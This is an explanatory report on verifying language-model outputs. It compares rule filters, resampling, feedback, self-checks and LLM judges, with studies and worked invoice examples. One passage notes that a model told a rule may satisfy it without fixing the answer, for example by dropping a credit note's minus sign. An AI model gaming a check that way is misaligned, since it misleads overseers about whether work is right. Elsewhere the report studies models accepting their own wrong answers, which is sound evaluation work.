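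The firm still has to decide whether to release the unjudged answers, withhold them or send them to a clerk. If they are right 98 percent of the time, like the newer model's other answers, releasing them does more good than harm unless a wrong total does more than 49 times as much harm as a right one does good. But answers that code can't read may well be wrong more often than the rest, because a model that is failing at the task can produce a garbled reply. The firm should label a sample of them as right or wrong before deciding.

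### A second look at rejected answers

The third repair is to have something more flexible than the rule review each rejection. TinyV is a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that Xu and colleagues trained on 159,000 examples, half of them right answers and half wrong. It reviews only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects, so using it as part of the grader adds only about 6 percent overhead to training a model. Models trained this way scored higher than those trained with Prime Verifier alone. However, Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

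Huang and colleagues measured both sides with other models. Each reviewed the answers to Skywork-OR1 problems that the Hugging Face grader had rejected.

| Method | False rejection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 12.3% | 98.8% |
| With a second look by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8.1% | 97.6% |
| With a second look by general-verifier | 2.4% | 98.0% |

General-verifier, a model trained to compare answers, recovered most of the right answers the grader had rejected. About one in seven of the answers it restored was wrong, but precision fell only slightly because the grader had already accepted many more answers than the model restored. If a less accurate model wrote the answers, more of the rejected ones would be wrong, and a second check would have more chances to accept a wrong answer.

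Reviewing rejected answers can correct mistakes that normalising can't. A reviewer who recognises a credit note can approve its negative total, and one who finds the same new supplier in ten rejected invoices can have the database updated. A model reviewing a rejected invoice total has a harder task than TinyV or general-verifier. Those two are given the reference answer, so they only have to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. The invoice reviewer has no correct total and must work from the invoice itself.

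## Is it better to discard an answer or to ask again?

When an answer fails the filter, asking the model again usually produces more right answers than discarding the failed answer, but it also lets more wrong ones through. Discarding is better if the harm from those wrong answers outweighs the benefit of the extra right ones, or if the rule rejects every right answer to the question.

### When all questions are equally hard

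Suppose the firm asks the model again until an answer passes. It uses the older model from the earlier comparison, which is right 80 percent of the time, and the same filter, which rejects half of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones. Each attempt has a 76 percent chance of producing a right answer that passes, a 10 percent chance of a wrong answer that passes, and a 14 percent chance of an answer that is rejected.

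If every question is equally hard and the attempts are independent, the chances of getting a right answer that passes and a wrong answer that passes don't change from one attempt to the next. A right answer that passes is 7.6 times as likely as a wrong one that passes, so asking again leaves precision at 88.4 percent.

Coverage rises, though. If an attempt passes with probability s, here 86 percent, coverage after N attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. That gives 98.0 percent after two attempts and 99.7 percent after three. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves the resulting formula for yield:

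yield after N attempts = single-pass precision × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Yield rises from 76.0 percent with one attempt to 86.6 percent with two and 88.1 percent with three, and can't exceed 88.4 percent. For 1,000 documents, discarding every rejected answer leaves 760 right answers and 100 wrong ones to release, while asking again until an answer passes gives 884 right and 116 wrong. The extra answers released are right as often as those released on the first attempt, so if releasing those does more good than harm, retrying does too, apart from the cost of the calls.

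In practice, attempts aren't fully independent. *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) ran Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B three times on the same 300 problems. On about 21 percent of the problems that a model got wrong, it gave the same wrong answer every time. A rule that rejects such an answer once will reject it on every retry, so coverage stays below 100 percent.

### When some questions are harder

Now suppose the model is right 98 percent of the time on half the documents and 62 percent of the time on the other half. The average is still 80 percent, and a single pass gives the same results as before. But 79 percent of the rejected documents come from the harder half, so most retries go to documents the model often gets wrong.

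| Attempts allowed | Coverage | Yield | Precision | Share right among answers added by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 76.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 85.3% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 86.9% | 87.3% | 77.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 87.3% | 87.3% | – |

Unlimited retries raise yield from 76.0 to 87.3 percent. They also lower precision from 88.4 to 87.3 percent, because only about 80.5 percent of the answers they add are right.

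Whether to retry now depends on the harm of a wrong answer, w, compared with the value of a right one, b. Releasing an answer that passes the first time is still worthwhile if w is below 7.6b, but the limit is 4.3b for a second attempt and 3.4b for a third. If a wrong total does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the firm should release the answers that pass the first time and discard the rest.

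### A limit that more attempts can't remove

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, gave the first full account of this limit. They studied programming tasks, using the ordinary tests from the HumanEval benchmark as the filter and the much larger test suite of HumanEval+ as the grader. One task was to write a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also converted each number to a whole number. It passed the ordinary tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended tests, which included decimals.

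The researchers generated at least 200 programs per task with each model and calculated the precision that unlimited resampling would reach. This precision was lower for weaker models, many of which could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they were resampled.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic, since the same filter has lower precision when the model is less accurate. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that the formula for the share of passing answers that are wrong doesn't include the number of attempts.

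Stroebl and colleagues gave each right program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of between 0 and 8, with no penalty for computing. At a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. Across their tests, the best limit was often below ten, and it was zero when the penalty was high enough. For some models it was much higher when the penalty was low, and the researchers could not explain why.

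They attribute the low limits to most tasks being either easy or hard for a given model. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated that 58 percent of tasks were easy, with 87 percent of programs right, and 42 percent were hard, with 13 percent right. The tests caught 75 percent of wrong programs. With these values, 83.5 percent of the programs that pass on the first attempt are right, compared with 58.0 percent on the second and 41.8 percent on the third. A second attempt is worthwhile only if w is less than 1.4b, and a third only if w is less than 0.7b.

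### What later studies found

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that it replicated the link between a model's ability and the tests' false positive rate on three sets of programming tasks, but it uses a different measure from Stroebl and colleagues. They focus on the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measures the share of wrong programs that pass, which rises as models improve, so the tests catch a smaller share of them. Both results can be true because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but the ones it does write are harder to catch.

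In the same study, the average success rate was a poor guide to how much asking again would help. Llama 3 8B solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96 percent of the time. The measured figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to a second model may not help much either, because Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B tended to fail on the same problems. Their success rates on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80.

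A firm with a fixed budget also has to decide which questions to retry. If the model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, the probability that it fails exactly k times before its first right answer is p(1 − p)ᵏ. One more attempt is therefore most useful on questions of medium difficulty. A second attempt helps most when p is 50 percent, and a fourth when p is 25 percent. The model has probably solved easier questions already, and will probably fail again on harder ones. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) surveys 221 papers on dividing computing effort between questions and finds at least 13 that give the hardest questions the most attempts.

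Bae also tested a method that uses a related model's past results to choose which problems to retry. On the hardest set, with an average of 16 attempts per problem, the method raised the share of problems solved from 14 to 27 percent. This gain remained when the checker rejected 20 percent of right answers, but it almost disappeared when the checker passed 5 percent of wrong ones. If a model is right only 1 percent of the time, a filter that catches 95 percent of wrong answers still passes about five wrong answers for every right one.

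Adding tests does not necessarily raise the catch rate. *Verification Trap* (2026) used model-written tests to help choose among 64 candidate programs for tasks that rested on a false premise. Going from 5 to 30 tests barely reduced wrong choices on HumanEval+, because the extra tests often still missed the cases that would have exposed the false premise.

### When a stricter filter pays

Rejecting a right answer does less harm when the firm resamples, since the next attempt may pass, but a wrong answer that passes is not retried. A stricter filter can therefore be the better choice when the firm resamples, even if it is the worse choice when the firm discards rejected answers. Suppose a stricter filter catches 80 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones, and all questions are equally hard for the older model.

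| Filter | Yield if the firm discards | Yield with unlimited resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Original: c = 50%, f = 5% | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| Stricter: c = 80%, f = 20% | 64.0% | 94.1% |

This works only if false rejections happen by chance. Suppose instead that the original filter rejects every right total on credit notes, which make up 5 percent of the documents, and no right totals on other documents. The first pass gives the same yield and precision as before. But only a wrong total can pass on a credit note, so unlimited resampling eventually releases a wrong total for each credit note. Precision falls to 84.4 percent, and yield is also 84.4 percent.

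A limit of three attempts avoids most of this damage. Yield is still 84.4 percent, but precision is 87.6 percent because the system gives no answer for about 73 percent of the credit notes.

Stroebl and colleagues mention that a checker could reject every right answer to a question, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. Their experiments could not show this because they left out tasks on which programs passed the extended tests but failed the ordinary ones. Rules with exceptions, such as the one against negative totals, do reject every right answer to some questions.

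### Telling the model what failed

Re-prompting with feedback gives the model information it can use to change its answer. *DSPy Assertions* (2023) was an early system based on this idea. It extended DSPy, a framework for writing programs that call language models, so that developers could state rules in code. When an output breaks a rule, the program asks the model again with a message describing the failure. Results improved substantially in four case studies, which measured both how often outputs followed the rules and how well they did the task.

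Those two measures can differ, because a model given the rule may satisfy it without correcting the answer, for example by dropping the minus sign from a credit note's total. Passing is then weaker evidence that the answer is right. If every revised answer passes, the filter removes none of them, and precision is the share of revisions that are right. In the example with mixed difficulty, 81.3 percent of the answers that passed on a plain second attempt were right, so revisions that always pass would have to be right more often than that to give higher precision.

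This is less of a problem when passing the check almost guarantees that an answer is correct. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five models to prove that pairs of small programs do the same thing. Code checked each step of a proof, and a solver checked any claims the model had assumed, although the solver followed loops only to a limited depth. A model therefore couldn't get a proof accepted just by changing its form.

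Each model worked on 200 pairs. With one proof per pair and no feedback, the checker accepted 56.4 percent of proofs. With feedback, it accepted 79.7 percent. The chance of recovery depended on what had gone wrong first:

| First failure | Initially rejected | Later accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid step in the proof | 159 | 78.6% |
| Code could not parse the proof | 170 | 74.1% |
| False or unsupported claim within the proof | 61 | 57.4% |
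| Proof of a different statement from the one requested | 46 | 37.0% |

The feedback process also allowed up to three proofs, with extra chances to fix unreadable ones, and Wang and colleagues did not compare it with plain resampling. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra attempts. GPT-6 Luna rose from 40.5 to 73.5 percent, but three independent attempts could have reached 78.9 percent if all the pairs were equally hard. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 54.5 to 97.5 percent, more than the 90.6 percent that three independent attempts would give under the same assumption. Feedback probably helped Opus, though the extra chances to fix unreadable proofs may account for some of the difference.

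The process also appears to have lost some good proofs. It recovered 303 of the 436 initially rejected proofs, but the number accepted rose by only 233, so about 70 tasks had an accepted proof without feedback but not with it. This may be because the process also asked models to fill in claims they had assumed, which could introduce errors into a valid proof. Keeping every proof that had already passed would have brought the total to 86.7 percent. The firm should therefore re-prompt only when an answer fails.

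### Correcting slips as they happen

A model can also receive feedback before it finishes an answer. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, used ordinary code to check equations while a model was writing its solution. The code substitutes numbers for the variables and compares the two sides. If they differ, the code deletes any text after the faulty line, adds a sentence giving the two values, and lets the model continue. If it can't evaluate an equation, it does nothing.

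With the correction, accuracy on 2,700 algebra and calculus problems rose from 62.4 to 68.0 percent for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2 to 48.2 percent for Gemma-4-12B, and from 23.4 to 24.8 percent for Qwen3-4B. The models wrote 6 to 7 percent more tokens. Among solutions with a flagged equation, accuracy was 6.0 to 10.2 points higher than for comparable solutions without the correction, while accuracy among the rest hardly changed.

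The check catches wrong signs and faulty expansions, but not a correct calculation based on a misread question. It helps most on problems that the model solves inconsistently. About 82 percent of Qwen3-30B's net gain came from problems that the model had solved in one, two or three of four other attempts without checks. Bae similarly found that retries help most on questions of medium difficulty.

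### When feedback doesn't help

Feedback worked much less well in Huang's tests of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on tasks such as competition mathematics, logic and questions about scientific papers. When a check flagged an answer and the model tried again with feedback, it reached a right answer in about 14 percent of 587 cases. The rate was only 5 to 16 percent according to the text, but the detailed results are slightly higher. They range from 10.9 to 16.3 percent in eight of ten combinations of model and method, and are 22.2 and 44.4 percent in the other two, which had only nine cases each.

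Both models seldom found the right answer after being told theirs was wrong, but these tasks were hard for them. Without any checks, they scored only 12 to 18 percent. Huang doesn't compare feedback with a plain retry on the flagged answers, so the low success rate doesn't show that feedback was useless.

Problems of form were easier to fix in the same study. Six models had to write software patches in a format that other programs could apply. Without help they never used the format, so they scored zero for form. When the system requested the format and retried failures, they scored between 82 and 87 out of 100. But this score doesn't show whether a patch fixed the fault.

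Feedback also helps little when the answer was already right. *Finbot* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment-support assistant that checks amounts, dates and other claims against a customer's records. If a draft fails, the model gets one chance to repair it. If the repair also fails, code builds an answer from the records or quotes the relevant policy. If neither is possible, the assistant refuses to answer.

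In a test on 30 questions, 29 first drafts were correct, but the checks blocked 16 of them, a false rejection rate of 55 percent. Without the option to quote a policy, the assistant released 17 answers. At least 13 were first drafts that had passed, so repair and the answers built from records together added at most four. Quoting the policy raised the total to 26 and cut refusals from 13 to 4, and two of the remaining refusals were appropriate. None of the released answers was wrong, but with only 26 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 11 percent.

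Correcting the rules may help more than asking the model to work around them. In a separate test, Finbot's checks rejected 114 of 1,120 correct drafts, all because of the phrase "has not settled yet" in answers about pending transfers.

These results suggest that feedback repairs errors of form and local mistakes better than misunderstandings. A message about a missing bracket almost contains the correction, and one that gives the two sides of a false equation shows the model where to look. But a model that has misunderstood the problem and proved the wrong statement needs a new plan.

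No study tested this explanation directly. The low recovery rate for proofs of the wrong statement may also be partly due to which models wrote them. In the proof experiment, GPT-6 Luna wrote 21 of the 46 such proofs, while Opus, which recovered from almost all its failures, wrote only 5.

### Calls, tokens and delay

Since most answers pass the first time, resampling adds few calls on average. In the example with mixed difficulty, allowing up to three attempts takes 17 percent more calls than allowing only one. The numbers below come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

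| Method | Extra work | Change in results |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling, at most three attempts (calculated example) | 17% more calls | Yield up 10.9 points, precision down 1.0 |
| Algebra checks by Elimelech and colleagues | 6–7% more tokens | Accuracy up 1.4–5.6 points |
| Proof feedback by Wang and colleagues | Up to three full proofs, plus corrections and added sub-proofs | Accepted proofs up 23.3 points |
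| Finbot's repair step | One more call for each failed draft | At most 4 more answers out of 30, including those built from records |

Repeated feedback can use far more tokens. Huang also tested Reflexion, a method in which a model writes notes on a failed attempt and starts again with those notes. Three rounds used 16 times as many tokens as a single answer and raised accuracy from 26.9 to 27.8 percent.

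An average also doesn't show how long some users wait. In the calculated example, 14 percent of documents need a second call and 2.6 percent need a third. The delay hardly matters for invoices that arrive by email, but it could matter to a customer waiting in a chat. The algebra checks avoid most of this delay because each takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time and runs while the model is still writing. With resampling, the firm can reduce the wait by requesting all three answers at once, but it pays for three calls on every document. Re-prompting with feedback can't run in parallel because each new request depends on how the previous answer failed.

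## Can the model check its own answer instead?

Self-verification needs no rules and works on any kind of text, but models often miss their own mistakes, and revising their answers turns some correct ones into wrong ones.

### Three forms and what they cost

In the simplest self-check, the firm sends the invoice and the extracted total back to the model in a new request and asks for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the total is correct. The system withholds the answer if the verdict is no, so the check has a catch rate and a false rejection rate, as a rule does.

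The model can also give a confidence score, which the system compares with a threshold. The model can write this score as a number beside its answer, but according to *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models do this poorly without training. One training method penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model that is right seven times in ten then gets the lowest average penalty by stating 0.7. The score can also be the probability that the model gives to the word "True" when the developer asks whether its answer is true or false.

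In the third form, the model criticises its answer and writes a new one. This differs from re-prompting with feedback because no outside check has found a fault. The method withholds no answers, so coverage stays at 100 percent, and precision and yield both equal accuracy. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used two calls for some tasks, one to answer and one to revise. For other tasks, they added a call between these two for a written critique.

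| Form | Calls per question, including the answer |
|---|---|
| Confidence number written with the answer | 1 |
| Yes-or-no verdict, or probability of "True" | 2, the second as short as one token |
| Revision without a separate critique | 2 |
| Critique, then revision | 3 |
| Answer and verdict repeated for up to 15 rounds | Up to 30 |

### An early negative result

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four puzzles. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour. Blocksworld requires a plan for rearranging blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names disguised.

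GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate request. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with its own criticism in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4 as judge with ordinary code that made no mistakes and returned only whether each solution was right. They also measured GPT-4's verdicts on a larger set of proposed solutions, and the last two columns show those results.

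| Puzzle | Right with one attempt | Right with GPT-4 as judge | Right with code as judge | GPT-4's catch rate | GPT-4's false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 89.6% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 93.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 81.4% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% |

GPT-4 caught most wrong solutions, but on two puzzles it also rejected nearly every right one. In graph colouring, it rejected a larger share of right solutions than of wrong ones, which is worse than rejecting at random, so it threw away good colourings and ended with later, worse attempts. Self-critique helped only on Blocksworld, where the false rejection rate was lowest. The drops on the Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld, two and four problems out of 100, could be due to chance, but the drop from 16 to 2 in graph colouring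 is too large for that.

### Why the writer and the judge make the same mistakes

Later studies more often find the opposite fault, that models accept wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. When each model judged its own answers in a new request, it accepted 71.0 percent of the wrong ones on average. On general images, that share was 22 to 34 points lower.

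The researchers also had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. Some models are more lenient judges than others, and some write more convincing errors. After adjusting for both differences, the researchers found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had written the answer itself.

Models probably have trouble checking their own answers because judging an answer often means solving the same problem again. When the models answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they repeated the error or gave a compatible answer in 79.0 percent of cases. For example, a model that misreads a smudged digit on an invoice will probably misread it again when it checks the total.

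Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. Across 37 models, checking their own answers brought smaller gains than having another model check them, and models accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Newer reasoning models may also have less to gain because they already check their work as they write. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of its solutions, compared with 1 to 2 percent for Llama 3.

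A model can also miss its own errors because they are hard to see. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at finding errors when the solutions were its own. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's result may not be due to a bias towards its own work.

Asking the same judge several times helps less than independent checks would. Suppose a judge accepts 40 percent of wrong answers and an answer must pass three times in a row. Independent verdicts would let through 6.4 percent of wrong answers, but a judge that misses the same errors every time still lets through 40 percent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the cases in between by giving each error its own probability of acceptance. Errors with a probability near one pass almost any number of repeated checks, while each extra check is another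 chance to reject a right answer.

Using a separate model as judge can help even if that model is weaker. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend its answers to 198 graduate-level science questions against a judge. In one version, Sonnet played both roles in a single call and always accepted its own answer until the researchers required it to raise at least one challenge first. In another, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. The researchers also tried a method with no judge, which releases an answer only if Sonnet gives it eight times out of eight.

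| Method | Calls | Coverage | Precision | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet judges itself | 1 | 63% | 83.9% | 52% | 33% |
| Haiku judges Sonnet | About 3 | 77% | 84.2% | 47% | 16% |
| Eight answers must agree | 8 | 72% | 91.5% | 63% | 21% |

The last two columns are approximate because they are based on the final answers, and some answers changed along the way. Haiku caught a slightly smaller share of wrong answers than Sonnet, but it rejected half as large a share of right ones. Requiring eight answers to agree gave the highest precision but took eight calls.

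### Confidence scores

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested the probability of "True" as a confidence score for five small models on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, the school science test, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The best results came from Qwen-7B:

| Questions | Coverage | Precision | Yield | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
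|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 100% | 60.2% | 60.2% | – | – |
| | 80% | 72.9% | 58.3% | 46% | 3% |
| | 50% | 87.9% | 44.0% | 85% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA | 100% | 52.9% | 52.9% | – | – |
| | 80% | 60.5% | 48.4% | 33% | 9% |
| | 50% | 64.9% | 32.5% | 63% | 39% |

On ARC-Challenge, withholding the 20 percent of answers with the lowest scores removed almost half the errors and few right answers. Of the released answers, 27.1 percent were wrong, compared with 36.9 percent at the same coverage when Phalod instead ranked answers by the average probability the model gave to each token.

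But the extra call may be unnecessary. Phalod also tested a method without one, which scores each option by the probability of its whole text. At 80 percent coverage, its error rates were 23.5 percent on ARC-Challenge and 37.5 percent on TruthfulQA, compared with 27.1 and 39.5 percent for self-verification. Part of the difference may arise because this method sometimes picks a different option. At 50 percent coverage on ARC-Challenge, self-verification had the lower error rate, at 12.1 percent compared with 14.8 percent.

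For some models, the self-check was useless or harmful. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B scored a right answer higher than a wrong one 49 percent of the time, about the same as chance. TinyLlama did so only 36 percent of the time, so withholding its low-scoring answers would tend to remove right ones. The wording of the self-check also mattered. Asking Qwen-1.5B to audit its answer, instead of asking whether the answer was correct, raised its figure from 55 to 62 percent.

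### Agents that test their own work

An agent with access to a computer can gather evidence about its answer by running tests or inspecting files. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on 89 command-line tasks. The researchers found the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state on a fresh machine and ran the official grader. They then compared the grader's result with the results of the agent's own checks.

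| | Average of ten agents | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solutions that were right | 31.9% | 49.2% | 12.0% |
| Catch rate | 61.4% | 49.6% | 69.8% |
| False rejection rate, at most | 9.8% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Block precision | 92.65% | 86.9% | 98.7% |
| Precision when the check found no error | 51.52% | 64.2% | 29.8% |
| Detected errors later repaired | 49.4% | 75.5% | 23.7% |

When an agent's check reported an error, the solution was wrong in 92.65 percent of cases. That figure is high partly because 68 percent of all first solutions were wrong, so flagging solutions at random would have been right 68 percent of the time. Passing the check was weak evidence that a solution was right, since only 51.52 percent of the solutions that passed were. GPT-5.5 caught a smaller share of its errors than Qwen3.5-9B did, which fits the earlier finding that stronger models make errors that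 are harder to see.

These checks use real commands, so the agent does not have to rely on its own judgement alone. But the agent still chooses what to test, and if it has misunderstood the task, it may write tests based on the same misunderstanding. The measured rates are also somewhat inaccurate, because language models read the recordings and classified what each check had shown. The best of the three models agreed fully with human-reviewed labels 87 percent of the time, on a sample of 20.

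Even so, the work that followed the first solution raised the average success rate from 31.9 to 57.3 percent. Agents can also learn to check better. Luo and colleagues raised the success rates of three smaller models by 9.7 to 16.9 points by training them on examples in which a stronger model checked and repaired their solutions.

### Revision can spoil right answers

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open models to reconsider their answers to up to three sets of questions. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and question set.

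Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered 1,220 of 1,319 school mathematics problems correctly at first. Revision corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 right ones wrong, leaving 1,216 right. The net loss of four could easily be chance, and many of the model's attempts hit a length limit before it had finished reasoning. On the same problems, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 percentage points, correcting 381 wrong answers and making 44 right ones wrong.

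Llama gained so much because it had so many errors to correct. If p is the share of answers that are right at first, Zhang's formula for the effect of revision is:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × share of wrong answers corrected − p × share of right answers spoiled

Llama changed 19.1 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 2.5 percent for Phi, but only 17 percent of Llama's initial answers were right. At Phi's rates, revision breaks even when 91.5 percent of the initial answers are right. Phi started at 92.5 percent, so revision made it slightly less accurate. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer errors to fix, which also makes a filter less useful.

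Changing a right answer to a wrong one is worse than withholding it. Withholding it loses b, the value of a right answer, but a bad revision also releases a wrong answer, with harm w, so it loses b + w. A good revision replaces a wrong answer with a right one and gains b + w. Ignoring the cost of the model calls, revision is therefore worthwhile if good revisions outnumber bad ones, however harmful a wrong answer is. A firm that can't tell which are more common could have the model judge its answers instead of revising them, and withhold the doubtful ones.

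The wording of the request affects the balance between errors fixed and right answers lost. Zhang tried five instructions with 11 models on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. The more strongly an instruction encouraged switching, the more right answers the models changed to wrong ones.

Stav and colleagues found much better results on problems where checking is easy. In one test, five models had to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Reviewing their answers removed an average of 66 percent of their errors. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent, and it spoiled no right answers. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected wrong answers on 10.6 percent of the questions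 and spoiled right ones on 9.3 percent. The spoiled answers were 27 percent of those it had first got right, and the net gain was about one point.

Newer models handle some logic puzzles far better than GPT-4 did in 2024. But self-revision worked best on a task where a few lines of code can check whether a formula is true, with no errors and no second call to the model.

### Free text, thresholds and repeatability

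Self-verification is most useful where nobody can write a good rule. If the firm asks the model to summarise a supplier's complaint, code can check the summary's length and search for the invoice number, but it can't tell whether the summary reverses who owes money to whom. The model can at least try to judge that. But the evidence for such uses is thin. Phalod, Sedoc and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, and Stav and colleagues list summaries and long-form writing among the tasks they did not cover.

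With a confidence score, the firm can also adjust the threshold, which it can't do with a yes-or-no rule. This helps only if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Qwen-7B's scores did so on school science questions, but TinyLlama's did not on questions about misconceptions.

Repeatability is harder to get because a model's verdict, unlike a rule's, can vary with random sampling and the wording of the prompt. Turning off sampling removes one source of variation, but Sedoc and colleagues point out that providers can update a hosted model or change how they run it without documenting the change. The firm would then have to remeasure the catch rate and false rejection rate, but it might not know it needed to.

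## How do rules compare and combine with LLM checkers?

In the most complete direct comparison, a set of rules rejected far fewer right answers than most language models did, while the best models caught more errors than the rules did. Using both can catch more errors than using either alone, but the result depends heavily on which answers each one checks.

### Rules and models on the same citations

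*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared checkers on 1,119 entries from reference lists, 513 valid and 606 false. Nearly all the valid entries came from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The researchers made most of the false ones by altering real entries, for example by swapping the authors or changing a word in the title. Others came from language models or from published papers that cited nonexistent works.

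The rule-based checker, bibtex-updater, first looks for simple faults, such as a year in the future or a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) that leads nowhere. It then searches several databases, picks the record closest to the entry, and compares the two field by field. The title counts for 70 percent of the match and the authors for 30 percent when it picks the record. The checker can verify an entry, report a mismatch or leave it undecided. It left 154 of the 1,119 entries undecided, and the main results count these as passed.

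The language models judged each entry from memory in a single call, unless otherwise noted in the table. The last column is calculated for a reference list in which 2 percent of citations are false.

| Checker | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Block precision at 2% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
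| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.6, free to call bibtex-updater | 99.0% | 43.1% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 on unresolved entries | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected about as few valid entries as the rules did, but it missed more than half of the false ones. Sonnet caught more false entries than the rules did but rejected three times as many valid ones. When working from memory, the other models in the table caught 84 to 91 percent of false entries but rejected at least 41 percent of valid ones.

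The models' rates also changed for reasons unrelated to the citations. On a sample of 150 entries, shortening the instructions cut GPT-5.1's false rejection rate from 58.0 to 21.2 percent and its catch rate from 91.4 to 72.0 percent. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.7, four months apart with the same prompt and settings, gave false rejection rates of 7.2 and 15.4 percent. GPT-5.1 also tended to treat papers published after its training as false, and it rejected 75.9 percent of valid entries for papers from 2024 and 2025.

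The rules' results varied less on similar material. On a second set of 831 entries, bibtex-updater caught 83.8 percent of false entries and rejected 8.0 percent of valid ones. It is also much cheaper to run, at a fraction of a cent per entry.

### Why lookups led to more false rejections

Sonnet wrongly rejected more real papers when it had access to databases, which ought to have helped it recognise them. Its false rejection rate was 43.1 percent when it could call bibtex-updater, compared with 12.7 percent from memory in a run from the same period. Kim and colleagues found that models with lookups tended to reject an entry as soon as one search returned nothing. No database lists every paper, so a real paper is often missing from at least one.

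To test this explanation, the researchers took the models out. They had code search three databases for each title and tried three ways of turning the results into a decision:

| Reject the entry when | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| At least two lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The searches were the same each time, so the decision rule accounts for the whole difference. Rejecting a citation only when all three databases lack the paper removes most false rejections, but it catches only works that don't exist. If a citation gives a real paper the wrong authors or conference, the paper's title is still in the databases. The field-by-field comparison in bibtex-updater catches many of those errors, so its catch rate reaches 82.0 percent with about the same false rejection rate as the last row.

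A firm that looks up suppliers in several registers faces the same choice. If it rejects any tax number missing from even one register, each register it adds will produce more false rejections.

### Ways to combine the two

There are three main ways to use a rule-based filter together with an LLM checker.

The system can require an answer to pass both. As when a filter gains another rule, both the catch rate and the false rejection rate rise. If the two checkers make their mistakes independently, the combined rates are:

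c = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

f = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

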